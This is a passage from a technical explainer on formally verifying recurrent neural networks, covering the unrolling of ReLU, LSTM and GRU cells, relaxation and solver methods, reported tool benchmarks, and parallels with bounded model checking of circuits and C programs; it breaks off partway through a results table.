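If the query is whether the one-neuron network's output can reach 16 within 100 steps, there are 2^100 possible activation patterns. But if the solver happens to try the active case first at every step, it finds a violation with its first linear program, since inputs of 3 bring the output to 18 at step 6. Running the network on a few extreme input sequences could also find this counterexample without a solver.

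A longer horizon can even make such a query easier, because violations that were impossible over fewer steps can occur in many patterns. This probably happened in the pendulum experiment at T = 8. Solving time also depends partly on luck. If only a few patterns contain a violation, the solver may have to search for a long time, as with a formula that has only one satisfying assignment.

When a property is true, a short argument can sometimes rule out every pattern at once, as the bound of 15 does above, but no known method guarantees one in every case.

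### What the published timings leave open

The two experiments with RNSVerify are too small to establish a growth rate. The pendulum experiment stopped at eight steps. The speaker-recognition comparison used one network, and all of its answers were "unsatisfiable". Its only result beyond 20 steps is a timeout, which shows that the query would have taken more than 24 hours but not how much more.

Jacoby and colleagues also don't report how many neurons were unstable. One can't work this out from the query sizes in the pendulum experiment, because they increase by the same amount for every copy of the cell. Without this count, one can't tell whether the solver slowed down because the network had more relevant patterns or because loose bounds added false ones. In the rotation example, loose bounds alone add two binary variables at every step. Solving times can also differ a hundredfold between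 two networks of the same size because of how they were trained, so a curve from one trained network is a poor guide to another.

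## How are LSTM and GRU cells unrolled?

Long short-term memory (LSTM) cells and gated recurrent units (GRUs) unroll like ReLU cells, with one copy per step. Unlike ReLU cells, they multiply variables by each other and apply smooth nonlinear functions, so no finite list of linear cases describes them exactly. A verifier must therefore use an approximation, a tolerance or a search that may not finish.

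### The equations and the counts

An LSTM cell carries two vectors of n numbers from step to step, the hidden state h_t and a cell state c_t. In the notation used so far, its equations are:

```
f_t = σ(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t + b_g)     candidate
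c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1, tanh rises from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate sets how much of the candidate to add, and the output gate sets how much of the result to output.

A GRU has no separate cell state. It has an update gate v_t and a reset gate r_t:

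```
v_t = σ(W_v h_{t-1} + U_v x_t + b_v)
r_t = σ(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)
g_t = tanh(W_g (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + U_g x_t + b_g)
h_t = h_{t-1} + v_t ⊙ (g_t − h_{t-1})
```

Textbooks often write the last line as (1 − v_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + v_t ⊙ g_t, which has one more product but the same value. Some software libraries apply the reset gate after multiplying by W_g instead of before. This gives a different function with the same counts, so the unrolling must match the version the network uses.

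| Per hidden unit and step | ReLU cell | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pre-activations | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Activations | 1 ReLU | 3 sigmoids, 2 tanh | 2 sigmoids, 1 tanh |
| Products of two variables | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Numbers passed to the next step | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An LSTM with 32 units, unrolled over 7 steps, has 1,120 smooth activations and 672 products, while a ReLU cell with the same number of units and steps has 224 ReLUs. If c_0 = 0, the first forget gate multiplies zero, which removes 32 sigmoids and 32 products.

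### Copying stays exact, but the constraints are no longer linear

The earlier proof that the unrolled network equals the recurrent one relied only on the cell being a function, so it also applies to the LSTM if (h_t, c_t) replaces h_t. However, the hidden state of an LSTM can be negative, so later ReLU layers can no longer pass it on unchanged. Since it always lies between −1 and 1, it is enough to add 1 before those layers and subtract 1 after them.

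An MILP solver can handle a ReLU cell because the cell becomes linear once each neuron is fixed as active or inactive. The sigmoids and products of variables in LSTM and GRU cells stay nonlinear however finely their ranges are split. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the MILP method of Akintunde and colleagues as limited to ReLU networks. Some optimisation packages, including recent versions of Gurobi, accept products of variables, but they solve such problems by repeatedly splitting ranges, and only to a numerical tolerance.

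In theory, the products in a gated cell are easier to handle than the sigmoids and tanhs. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) notes that SMT solving over nonlinear real arithmetic is sound and complete for polynomials, which include products. Sigmoid and tanh, however, involve the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and exponentials, and the question is still open. If the sigmoids and tanhs are replaced with piecewise-linear functions, such as the "hard sigmoid" that some libraries offer, a complete procedure exists in principle, although such procedures can be extremely slow.

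### Bounding one product

Most practical methods replace each product by linear inequalities that contain it. Suppose one entry of the forget gate lies in [0.4, 0.6], the corresponding entry of the old cell state lies in [−1, 1], and p = f·c. Each factor's distance from the end of its range is non-negative, and so is the product of two such distances. For example, (f − 0.4)(c + 1) ≥ 0 expands to fc ≥ 0.4c − f + 0.4. The four possible pairs give the McCormick inequalities:

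```
p ≥ 0.4c − f + 0.4
p ≥ 0.6c + f − 0.6
p ≤ 0.6c − f + 0.6
p ≤ 0.4c + f − 0.4
```

The error is largest at the middle of the ranges, f = 0.5 and c = 0, where the true product is 0 but the inequalities allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The two upper bounds exceed the product by (0.6 − f)(c + 1) and (f − 0.4)(1 − c), which can't both be above 0.1. In general, the largest gap on either side is the product of the two ranges' widths divided by four, which here is 0.2 · 2/4 = 0.1. At the same point, interval arithmetic would have allowed p to be anything from −0.6 to 0.6.

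A linear program can use all four inequalities at once, but methods that propagate linear bounds use only one lower and one upper plane at a time. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) blend the two lower planes into one with an adjustable weight, do the same for the upper planes, and tune the weights to tighten the final bound. In the example, an equal blend gives 0.5c − 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.5c + 0.1, and every other blend is also sound.

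At the next step, the new forget gate multiplies the error. To follow this through, suppose that the forget gate stays in [0.4, 0.6] and the other product, i_t·g_t, stays in [−0.4, 0.4]. The cell state then never leaves [−1, 1], because 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 = 1. Let E_t be the largest error that the relaxed forget product can cause in c_t, for given values of the gates and the candidate. The old error shrinks to at most 0.6 of its size and the new product adds at most 0.1:

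E_t ≤ 0.6·E_{t-1} + 0.1.

Starting from an exact cell state, the bound is 0.1 after one step, then 0.16, 0.196 and 0.218, and it never exceeds 0.25.

With a forget gate in [0.8, 1], each product has the same gap of 0.1, but the old error may not shrink. As long as the cell state stays in [−1, 1], the error bound grows by 0.1 per step and reaches 1 after ten steps. LSTMs remember over long sequences by keeping the forget gate near 1, which also preserves relaxation error. The bound grows more slowly if the gate is also nearly constant. For a gate in [0.98, 1], each new product adds only 0.01.

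Error also travels through the hidden state into all four pre-activations of the next step, where the weights multiply it. The slopes of the activation functions limit its effect. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019), a stability study, uses the bounds on these slopes, which are 0.25 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. An error e in one hidden value that enters a forget gate through a weight of 2 therefore shifts that gate by at most 0.5e. Through the same weight, it could shift the candidate, which uses tanh, by as much as 2e.

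### Piecewise-linear approximation

Replacing each curve with short straight segments is one way to get back to an MILP. For the sigmoid, segments joining points on the curve spaced 0.5 apart along the input axis stay within about 0.003 of it. Covering the range [−4, 4] takes 16 segments. Tanh bends more sharply, so the same spacing gives an error of up to about 0.024. For products, one can divide the range of one factor into pieces and write the McCormick inequalities for each piece. Dividing the range of the forget gate above into four equal pieces reduces the largest gap from 0.1 to 0.025.

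The encoding must include the error. If S(z) is the approximated sigmoid, the constraint on the gate f is

S(z) − 0.003 ≤ f ≤ S(z) + 0.003,

with the bound rounded up in practice. An "unsatisfiable" answer then proves the property for the original LSTM. A "satisfiable" answer may depend on values inside the error bands that no real run produces, so one has to run the returned inputs through the LSTM. The method is sound but not complete. Finer segments narrow the set of properties that it can't settle to those that hold by a very small margin.

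Without the error bands, the query is an exact query about a different network, so neither answer proves anything about the LSTM. The pendulum experiment, which used an approximated sine, had a similar weakness.

Encoding the segments requires many binary variables, one per segment in a direct encoding. For the LSTM with 32 units and 7 steps, 16 segments per activation would require 17,920 binary variables, before counting any for the products. Even a compact encoding that numbers the segments in binary would need four per activation, or 4,480 in total. The ReLU cell needs at most 224.

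### Nonlinear SMT solvers

Some SMT solvers accept sigmoids, tanhs and products directly. *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions* (Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle, 2023) uses one such solver, iSAT, to verify safety properties of LSTMs. iSAT can combine "and", "or" and "not" with nonlinear constraints, including ones with exponentials. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) applies it to sigmoid networks. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used iSAT's successor, iSAT3, on a neural controller that balances a pole on a cart.

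The University of Freiburg's *iSAT3 Manual* (2016) describes the main idea as building interval constraint propagation into the clause-learning search of a SAT solver. The solver keeps an interval for every variable and uses each constraint to remove values that can't be part of a solution. For example, the query could be whether the product above, p = f·c, can reach 0.5, where f = σ(a) for a pre-activation a.

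1. Since f is at most 0.6, c must be at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.
2. Since c is at most 1, f must be at least 0.5.
3. Since the sigmoid is increasing and σ(0) = 0.5, a must be at least 0.

When the constraints rule out no more values, the solver splits an interval in two and continues with each half. If the query were p ≥ 0.7, the first step would require c ≥ 1.17, which is outside c's range, so the query would be unsatisfiable. The solver could then record a conflict clause, as it would for a ReLU network.

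An "unsatisfiable" answer is a proof if the solver rounds every interval outwards. Splitting may also leave a tiny box that the solver can neither exclude nor confirm. iSAT3 can stop there and return the box as a candidate solution. Another solver, dReal, instead returns either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable" for a tolerance δ chosen by the user. "δ-satisfiable" means that the constraints have a solution after being loosened by δ. For example, tanh(y) never reaches 1, but with δ = 0.001 dReal may return "δ-satisfiable" for the constraint tanh(y) ≥ 1, since tanh(4) is about 0.9993. dReal's method is complete up to a tolerance for queries with bounded variables.

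In an unrolled network, a tolerance of 0.001 on each constraint can allow an error larger than 0.001 in the output. Each step can add an error of δ, and the cell carries these errors forward as it does those from a relaxed product. Counting only what passes through the forget gate, errors of δ in each c_t add up to at most 2.5δ if the gate stays below 0.6, but can reach T·δ if the gate can equal 1.

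The choice also matters less for false properties, because once the solver proposes an input sequence, running the LSTM on it with outward rounding shows whether the violation is real, unless the output is extremely close to the threshold. As with ReLU networks, proving true properties takes more computation. Moradkhani (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, says networks are hard for existing solvers because of their size, nonlinearity and non-convexity. Each additional step adds n cell-state entries and 4n pre-activations whose ranges an interval solver has to narrow and may have to split.

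### Linear relaxation without splitting

A faster group of methods encloses each nonlinear operation between planes and propagates the resulting bounds through all T copies of the cell. These methods are sound, but a failed proof leaves the property undecided.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepPrism, a tool that treats σ(x)·tanh(y) as a single curved surface over a rectangle of possible x and y values. It encloses the surface in a prism with four vertical walls and slanted planes as its top and bottom. The prism's volume is the area of the rectangle times the prism's height at the centre. DeepPrism chooses both planes with one linear program, which minimises this height plus a penalty on tilt that keeps the prism's surface area small.

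The planes must enclose the surface at every point of the rectangle, but a linear program can impose that condition at only finitely many points. Ryou and colleagues had faced the same problem in their earlier tool, Prover, which fits each plane separately to sampled points, then calculates the largest violation anywhere in the rectangle and shifts the plane by that amount. Without such a shift, the bounds could exclude real behaviour, making the method unsound.

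Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and with the method from *RNN-Guard* (2023) on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each cut into a sequence of slices. An adversary could change every pixel by up to 0.012. Each table entry below gives the percentage of inputs proved robust and the running time, which appears to be in seconds per input. All three tools used one pair of planes per operation.

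| Network | DeepPrism | Prover | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 32 units, 1 layer | 83 / 1.79 | 45 / 1.47 | 40 / 5.84 |
| 7 steps, 32 units, 1 layer | 53 / 3.03 | 14 / 2.70 | 7 / 10.89 |
| 4 steps, 64 units, 1 layer | 88 / 3.15 | 81 / 2.84 | 53 / 11.60 |
| 4 steps, 128 units, 1 layer | 93 / 6.18 | 86 / 5.46 | 62 / 22.84 |
| 4 steps, 32 units, 2 layers | 68 / 3.57 | 49 / 3.02 | 25 / 11.83 |
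| 4 steps, 32 units, 3 layers | 59 / 5.25 | 25 / 4.56 | 20 / 17.71 |

DeepPrism's time rises by a factor of 1.7 between 4 and 7 steps, close to the 1.75-fold increase in the number of cells and far from the exponential growth of an exact search. However, the share of successful proofs falls from 83 to 53 percent for DeepPrism and from 45 to 14 percent for Prover. Both cases have 784 uncertain pixels in total, because adding steps only makes the slices thinner. The longer chain of relaxations is therefore the likely cause of the drop, although the two networks also differ in their training. Training may also explain why wider cells were easier to verify, since a larger query should not make verification easier.

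Prover has a second mode that combines several planes, so it can do better than this table suggests. It fits one pair of planes to the whole rectangle and one to each of four triangles within it, keeping every pair valid over the whole rectangle. It then uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best supports the property being verified. Ryou and colleagues show the effect on a single cell with one input in [−1.2, 1.2], where the second output must exceed the first. Using the plane with the smallest gap for each operation gives a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, which is too low to prove the property. The mixture raises the bound to 0.01, which is enough to prove it. The true minimum is about 0.10, so the mixture still loses most of the margin after one step.

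In Ryou and colleagues' own MNIST experiments, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01, the mixture verified 91 percent of inputs for 4 steps and 32 units in 14.5 seconds on average, and 63 percent for 7 steps in 32.1 seconds. For three layers and 4 steps, it verified 95 percent, compared with 65 percent for single planes. The researchers suspect that more layers give the gradient descent more planes to adjust.

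They also changed one slice at a time within the same 7-step network, which is better evidence that error accumulates over time. The largest change they could certify was smaller for early slices than for late ones, because an error from the first slice passes through every later copy of the cell.

Once DeepPrism also combines several planes, its advantage over Prover nearly disappears. How the rectangle is divided then matters more. For a two-layer network with 4 steps and changes of up to 0.020, DeepPrism verified 20 percent of inputs with four triangles and 54 percent with four smaller rectangles, in about 22 seconds each. Using sixteen rectangles raised this to 64 percent and took 38 seconds.

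#### Earlier tools and longer sequences

POPQORN, from 2019, was the first tool of this kind. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), it covers both LSTMs and GRUs. It solves a separate optimisation problem by gradient descent for each operation. In the comparison by Ryou and colleagues, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to bound changes to the first slice. Prover took 348 seconds with mixtures and 65 with single planes, and gave tighter results in both modes.

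Cert-RNN, which followed in 2021, uses zonotopes. These record how variables depend on each other, which avoids some of the error of plain intervals. Lin and colleagues say its bounds are tighter than POPQORN's for both the S-shaped curves and the products. *RNN-Guard* also uses zonotopes, in a modified form. POPQORN, Cert-RNN and *RNN-Guard* are all sound but not complete, like Prover and DeepPrism.

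Ryou and colleagues tested longer sequences, using recordings of spoken digits that averaged 14.7 steps and a network with two LSTM layers of 32 units. With single planes, Prover verified 86 percent of the inputs against changes 90 decibels quieter than the loudest point of the recording. Such changes are about 0.003 percent of the peak amplitude, so the guarantee covers only very faint noise. The system converts each recording into frequency data before passing it to the LSTM. Bounding this conversion with plain intervals lowered the success rate from 86 to 61 percent at −90 decibels, and from 70 to 20 percent at −80 decibels.

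DeepPrism improves little on Prover for speech. Lin and colleagues report 88 percent against 86 for spoken digits at −90 decibels, and 46 percent against 44 for a harder task with 35 different words at −100 decibels. The large gains on images evidently don't carry over to every kind of sequence. The gain on film reviews is in between, at 84 percent against 77 for the smallest change tested.

The largest LSTM that Ryou and colleagues verified has four layers of 256 units and uses motion-sensor data to recognise activities such as walking. Each step has 5,120 smooth activations and 3,072 products. Prover still ran faster on this network than on the speech networks, because it only had to compare the right answer with five alternatives.

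### Branch and bound on smooth functions

Linear relaxation can also be used within a search, as in GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN. If the first bounds fail to prove the property, GenBaB splits the range of a value inside the network, rather than branching on a binary variable, and keeps splitting the parts it can't yet prove.

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its error, but splitting a smooth function only reduces the error. In the product example, dividing the cell state's range at 0 halves the largest gap from 0.1 to 0.05. Getting the gap below 0.001 by repeatedly halving only that range takes 128 pieces, and this is just one of hundreds of products. Choosing what to split and where therefore matters more than it does for ReLUs.

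GenBaB chooses where to split a value by looking up a point that makes the bounding planes on both sides as tight as possible. It computes the lookup table once for each network, which took 761 seconds for an LSTM. To choose which value to split, it estimates the improvement from each candidate using linear bounds saved from the first pass. In an LSTM, c_t is often a useful candidate because it enters both tanh(c_t) and the forget-gate product at the next step, so one split tightens two relaxations.

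Shi and colleagues tested three LSTMs with a limit of 300 seconds per input. One is the 7-step MNIST network from the Prover experiments, tested with input changes of up to 0.01. The other two classify small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and were tested with input changes of up to 1/255.

| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
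| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

All numbers are out of 100 inputs. The CIFAR-10 rows look especially low because Shi and colleagues first removed the inputs that a basic version of CROWN could already verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Success rates on unfiltered inputs would be higher.

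Most of the gain over Prover comes from better relaxations, since splitting added only two, four and five proofs. The same search helped other networks far more, raising the number of proofs from 4 to 60 for a feed-forward network with sine activations and from 1 to 49 for a small vision transformer. One possible reason is that GenBaB saves time by not recomputing the ranges of later values after a split. In an LSTM, splitting c_1 would ideally narrow the ranges at every later step, but GenBaB keeps the old ranges.

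GenBaB is sound, but Shi and colleagues don't claim that it is complete. A search that eventually split every range finely enough and solved every relaxation exactly could in principle prove any property that holds with a positive margin. If the margin were exactly zero, the search might never stop splitting. In these experiments, the time limit ended unresolved searches much earlier. This left 14 inputs on the MNIST network, and 80 and 86 on the two CIFAR-10 networks, with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

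## How does this parallel bounded model checking of software and hardware?

Unrolling predates the verification of neural networks. Researchers began applying it to circuits in 1999, under the name bounded model checking (BMC), and to C programs a few years later.

### The formula

Model checking means deciding automatically whether every run of a system satisfies a property. The leading tools of the 1990s stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a graph representation of Boolean functions. BDDs could handle systems with hundreds of state variables but often ran out of memory on larger ones. In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed using a SAT solver instead and looking only for violations up to a chosen length k. If the property should hold in every state, the formula is

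Init(s_0) ∧ Step(s_0, s_1) ∧ … ∧ Step(s_{k-1}, s_k) ∧ (Bad(s_0) ∨ … ∨ Bad(s_k)).

Init describes the allowed starting states, Step relates each state to the next, and Bad describes a violation. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some run reaches a bad state within k steps.

*A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs* (Clarke, Kroening and Lerda, 2004) presented CBMC, a bounded model checker for software. According to the project page *Bounded Model Checking*, the hardware and software work shared the 2018 award of CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification.

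For the one-neuron network with inputs in [−3, 3], the question whether the output can reach 16 within five steps has the same form:

```
h_0 = 0
and  −3 ≤ x_t ≤ 3  and  h_t = ReLU(h_{t-1} + x_t)    for t = 1, ..., 5
and  (h_1 ≥ 16 or h_2 ≥ 16 or ... or h_5 ≥ 16)
```

The first line is Init, the second contains five copies of Step, and the third is Bad. The third line leaves out h_0 ≥ 16 because h_0 is fixed at 0. The other parts correspond as follows.

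| Part of the formula | Circuit | C program | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | contents of the registers | values of the variables | hidden state |
| Step | logic between the registers | loop body | cell |
| Free inputs | signals on the input pins | user input | input sequence x_1, …, x_T |
| Bad | forbidden register contents | failed assertion | condition Q |
| Solution | error trace | error trace | violating input sequence |

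In a closed loop, the state must include both the environment's state and the network's hidden state. In the earlier example of a point on a line, the position alone doesn't determine where the point goes next.

CBMC displays an error trace as a debugger would, and the user can step through it forwards or backwards. The user can read a violating sequence for a recurrent network the same way, by listing the input x_t and hidden state h_t at each step and looking for where h_t starts to go wrong.

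### Unwinding a C loop

A C program can run the one-neuron network in a loop. Suppose that the inputs are whole numbers from −3 to 3, that `relu` replaces negative numbers with 0, and that n is the length of the sequence:

```
h = 0;  t = 0;
while (t < n) {
  h = relu(h + x[t]);
  t = t + 1;
}
assert(h < 10);
```

CBMC unwinds the loop by copying its body a chosen number of times and putting each copy under an `if` with the loop's own condition. With three copies, this gives:

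```
h = 0;  t = 0;
if (t < n) { h = relu(h + x[t]);  t = t + 1; }
if (t < n) { h = relu(h + x[t]);  t = t + 1; }
if (t < n) { h = relu(h + x[t]);  t = t + 1; }
assert(!(t < n));      /* unwinding assertion */
assert(h < 10);
```

The `if` conditions let a shorter sequence skip the extra copies. The added line, which Clarke and colleagues call an unwinding assertion, states that no run needs a fourth iteration.

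CBMC then gives each variable a new name whenever the program assigns to it, which turns the assignments into equations. If n is always 3, the conditions are all true and the equations for h reduce to

h1 = relu(h0 + x[0]), h2 = relu(h1 + x[1]), h3 = relu(h2 + x[2]).

These equations are the constraints of the unrolled network. CBMC combines them with the negation of the assertions and passes the result to a SAT solver. Here t is 3 after the last copy, so the unwinding assertion holds, and h is at most 9, so the original assertion also holds, which gives a proof for the whole program.

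If n can be any number up to 10, the unwinding assertion fails, because a sequence of length 4 still has an input left after three copies. Raising the bound to four copies lets the solver find that the inputs 3, 3, 3, 3 give h = 12, which violates h < 10. Without the unwinding assertion, a tool that dropped all runs longer than three steps would have reported h < 10 as proved.

Sometimes no practical bound is large enough. In *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction*, Gadelha and colleagues give the example of a loop that counts an unknown unsigned integer down to 0, followed by an assertion that it equals 0. The assertion is obviously true, but unrolling the loop for a 32-bit integer can require over four billion copies of the loop body. They use a form of induction to prove properties beyond the bound.

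For a recurrent network, the bound is exact if every sequence has the same known length. A classifier that always reads an image as 7 slices runs its cell 7 times, so unrolling it over 7 steps covers everything it does. A translation system, or a controller that runs until someone switches it off, has no fixed number of steps, so unrolling it over T steps leaves its behaviour after step T unchecked.

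Unlike the unwound C program, an unrolled network contains no loop condition, so a neural network verifier can't detect that T is too small. It returns the same "unsatisfiable" whether or not T is large enough. The user has to confirm that the deployed system never runs its cell more than T times before resetting the hidden state.

Biere and colleagues encountered this limit in their experiments. They checked a circuit that lets only one of several users access a shared resource at a time, and wanted to prove that it eventually acknowledges every request. They had no upper bound on the length of a counterexample, so they could only show that there was none of length 5 or 10. When they removed some of the assumptions that made the property true, their tool found a counterexample instantly.

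### Where the parallel breaks

A SAT solver works with bits, and a circuit's registers contain bits. The usual encodings of a neural network use real numbers, so a SAT solver alone is not enough.

The transitions of a network are also much denser. Biere and colleagues use the example of a three-bit shift register, in which two bits take the value of a neighbour and the third takes a constant. Model checkers exploit this sparsity by removing every register that cannot influence the property. In a recurrent cell with 16 hidden units and 2 inputs, each pre-activation normally depends on all 18 values. Every hidden value can therefore affect every other after one step, so a model checker cannot remove any hidden units this way unless many weights are zero.

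The sums can be translated into bits, but solving the resulting problem takes a lot of computation because multiplication is hard for SAT solvers. In one of the 1999 experiments, Biere and colleagues proved that two designs of a 16-bit multiplier give the same results. The faster of their two SAT-based tools took 1,066 seconds for the 16 output bits. BMC still did better than the BDD-based tools, the better of which exceeded a gigabyte of memory halfway through. The 16-unit cell has 288 multiplications per step. They are easier than general multiplications because one factor is a fixed weight, but each needs its own bit-level circuit in every copy of the cell.

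The biggest difference concerns how far one has to search. A circuit with r one-bit registers has at most 2^r states. The shortest route to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so if no violation occurs within 2^r steps, none ever will. This number is far too large for most circuits, but Biere and colleagues describe two smaller ones:

- The *diameter* is the number of steps that is enough to get from any state to any other state reachable from it.
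- The *recurrence diameter* is the length of the longest run without a repeated state.

For a circuit that rotates the contents of its registers, the bounded check became a full proof because the recurrence diameter was proved to equal the number of registers.

The one-neuron network has neither number. Reaching 300 takes 100 steps and reaching 3,000 takes 1,000, so no fixed number of steps covers every reachable state. A run of inputs of 3 produces the states 3, 6, 9 and so on, with no repeats.

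Quantization, which stores a network's numbers in a few bits each, restores a finite limit. Suppose the hidden value is a whole number from 0 to 255 that stays at 255 when a sum would exceed it, and the inputs are whole numbers from −3 to 3. Moving from 0 to 255 takes at least 85 steps, and no other move needs more, so the diameter is 85. If no run violates a property of the hidden value within 85 steps, the property holds for sequences of every length. The recurrence diameter is 255, because a run can visit 0, 1, 2, …, 255 in order.

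For larger networks, a finite number of states is little help by itself, since sixteen hidden values of 8 bits each allow 2^128 combinations. The diameter may be much smaller, but it is also hard to find. Biere and colleagues could express it only with a formula that mixes "for all" and "there exists", and they knew of no efficient procedure for such formulas. The recurrence diameter needs only an ordinary SAT query, but it can be much larger than the diameter, as in the example.

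### Deepening the bound and reusing work

In practice, Biere and colleagues start with a small k and increase it until they find a violation or run out of time, so the first counterexample they find is as short as possible. For the one-neuron network and the threshold 16, the search stops at k = 6.

This technique also works unchanged on recurrent networks. Akintunde and colleagues' procedure for checking "C₂ comes to hold within k steps, and C₁ holds until then" already uses it.

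The queries for shorter horizons take less time than one might expect. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* gives solving times for a recurrent controller that lands a simulated spacecraft, for each horizon up to 10. With the recursive encoding of Hosseini and Lomuscio and the strictest limit on the craft's angle, horizons 1 to 9 took 1,523 seconds in total and horizon 10 took 1,392, so working up to horizon 10 took roughly twice as long as solving it alone. With the slower RNSVerify, horizons 1 to 4 took 2,361 seconds and horizon 5 took 8,649, so the shorter horizons added only 27 percent. The faster solving time grows with the horizon, the smaller the share of the total spent on the shorter horizons.

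A solver can save some of this time by reusing what it derived at smaller k. Going from k to k + 1 keeps all the earlier copies of Step, so any bound or conflict clause that follows from them alone remains valid. Conclusions that relied on the bad condition can't be reused. For example, in the earlier query h_2 ≥ 7, the solver derived that the second neuron must be active, but this is only true of runs that violate the property at step 2.

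Because the copies of a circuit's transition are identical, a model checker can sometimes also move a learned clause from one pair of steps to the next. For a network, this works only if the clause doesn't depend on bounds that change over time. In the one-neuron network, the pre-activation lies in [−3, 3] at step 1 but in [−3, 6] at step 2, so a clause that relies on the upper bound of 3 would be wrong one step later.

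*Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (2019) checks neural networks written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for graphics processors, by increasing the bound step by step. The published timings for recurrent agents come from running each horizon as a separate query, so they don't show how much time a solver could save by reusing work from earlier queries.

### Lasso search

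A finite run in which C never holds can refute the property "C eventually holds" only if it returns to an earlier state, since the system can then repeat the same cycle forever. Otherwise, C might hold one step later. A run that loops back this way is called a lasso, after its shape.

The shift register of Biere and colleagues contains a deliberate fault of this kind. It should be empty after three shifts, but each shift inserts a 1 instead of a 0. If the register starts as 111, it stays at 111, so a one-step loop proves that it may never become empty. In the one-neuron network, a constant input of 0 likewise keeps the output at 0, which refutes "the output eventually reaches 5".

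*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* uses both lasso search and ordinary bounded checks on recurrent agents. A bounded check can prove that a condition eventually holds by showing that every run reaches it within k steps, while a lasso on which the condition never holds can refute it. The experiment tested whether each of three controllers eventually swings a pendulum close to upright, using searches of up to 20 steps. Some searches reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

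The search needs exact constraints because over-approximated sets of states may overlap even when no real run repeats a state. The method would then report a false violation.

The algorithm as printed has a related error even with exact sets. It reports a lasso if the set of states reachable at step t overlaps the set reachable at any earlier step, but the shared state may belong to two different runs. Suppose a point starts anywhere in [0, 1] and moves 1 to the right at every step, while the agent's hidden state stays constant. After one step the point lies in [1, 2], so both sets contain position 1, and the algorithm would report that the point may never reach 10. But every run reaches 10 within ten steps, and none repeats a position. The formula of Biere and colleagues avoids this error by requiring the last state of a run to lead back to an earlier state of the same run. An MILP can do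 the same by setting the variables for the two steps equal, and the authors' implementation may already do so.

Real numbers create another difficulty, because a run can go on forever without repeating a state. The cell h_t = ReLU(0.5·h_{t-1}) with h_0 = 1 produces 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The claim that the cell eventually outputs 0 is false, but no lasso exists to refute it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with standard rounding, the value becomes exactly 0 at step 150, so the claim is true of the deployed network.

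### Branching environments and shallow bugs

If the environment is non-deterministic, a run can branch at every step. One may then want to verify statements such as "after every possible first move, some continuation reaches the goal". Computation tree logic (CTL) can express them, because it has separate operators for "in every run" and "in some run".

In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) study a bounded version of CTL, in which every statement covers a fixed number of steps. Their agents are feed-forward ReLU networks. A recurrent ReLU agent also fits their definitions if its hidden state is stored as part of the environment. The network then outputs its new hidden state along with its action and receives that state back at the next step.

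They prove that verifying bounded CTL is in coNEXPTIME and PSPACE-hard. The upper bound comes from their MILP encoding of the negated property. If the negation concerns all runs, the MILP must include constraints for each run. With b possible next states per step, there are b^k runs over k steps, or 59,049 when b = 3 and k = 10. Proving an MILP infeasible is a coNP problem. Because this MILP can be exponentially large, the verification problem is in coNEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of coNP.

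A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof uses logical formulas of the form "for every value of v_1 there is a value of v_2 such that …". The environment branches on the value of each variable in turn, the network counts how many clauses are true, and the CTL operators stand for "for every" and "there is". The exact difficulty is somewhere between the two bounds and is still unknown.

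Simple safety properties are easier to check. A single unsafe run is enough to violate "every run stays safe for k steps", so checking this property is coNP-complete, as are the bounded queries for deterministic environments.

The method targets shallow bugs, which occur within a few steps of the start. To find them faster, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues replace the single large MILP with many smaller ones for different branches. They can solve these in parallel and stop as soon as one contains a violation.

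They tested both versions on an agent that crosses a 3 × 3 grid of slippery ice with two holes. At each step, the agent has three possible moves, because it may go in its chosen direction or slip to either side. The agent always avoided the holes, but it was not guaranteed to reach the goal at step k. The times below are in seconds, and the separate MILPs ran one after another.

| Steps k | Avoids holes (true), single MILP | Avoids holes (true), separate MILPs | Reaches goal (false), separate MILPs |
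|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 0.29 |
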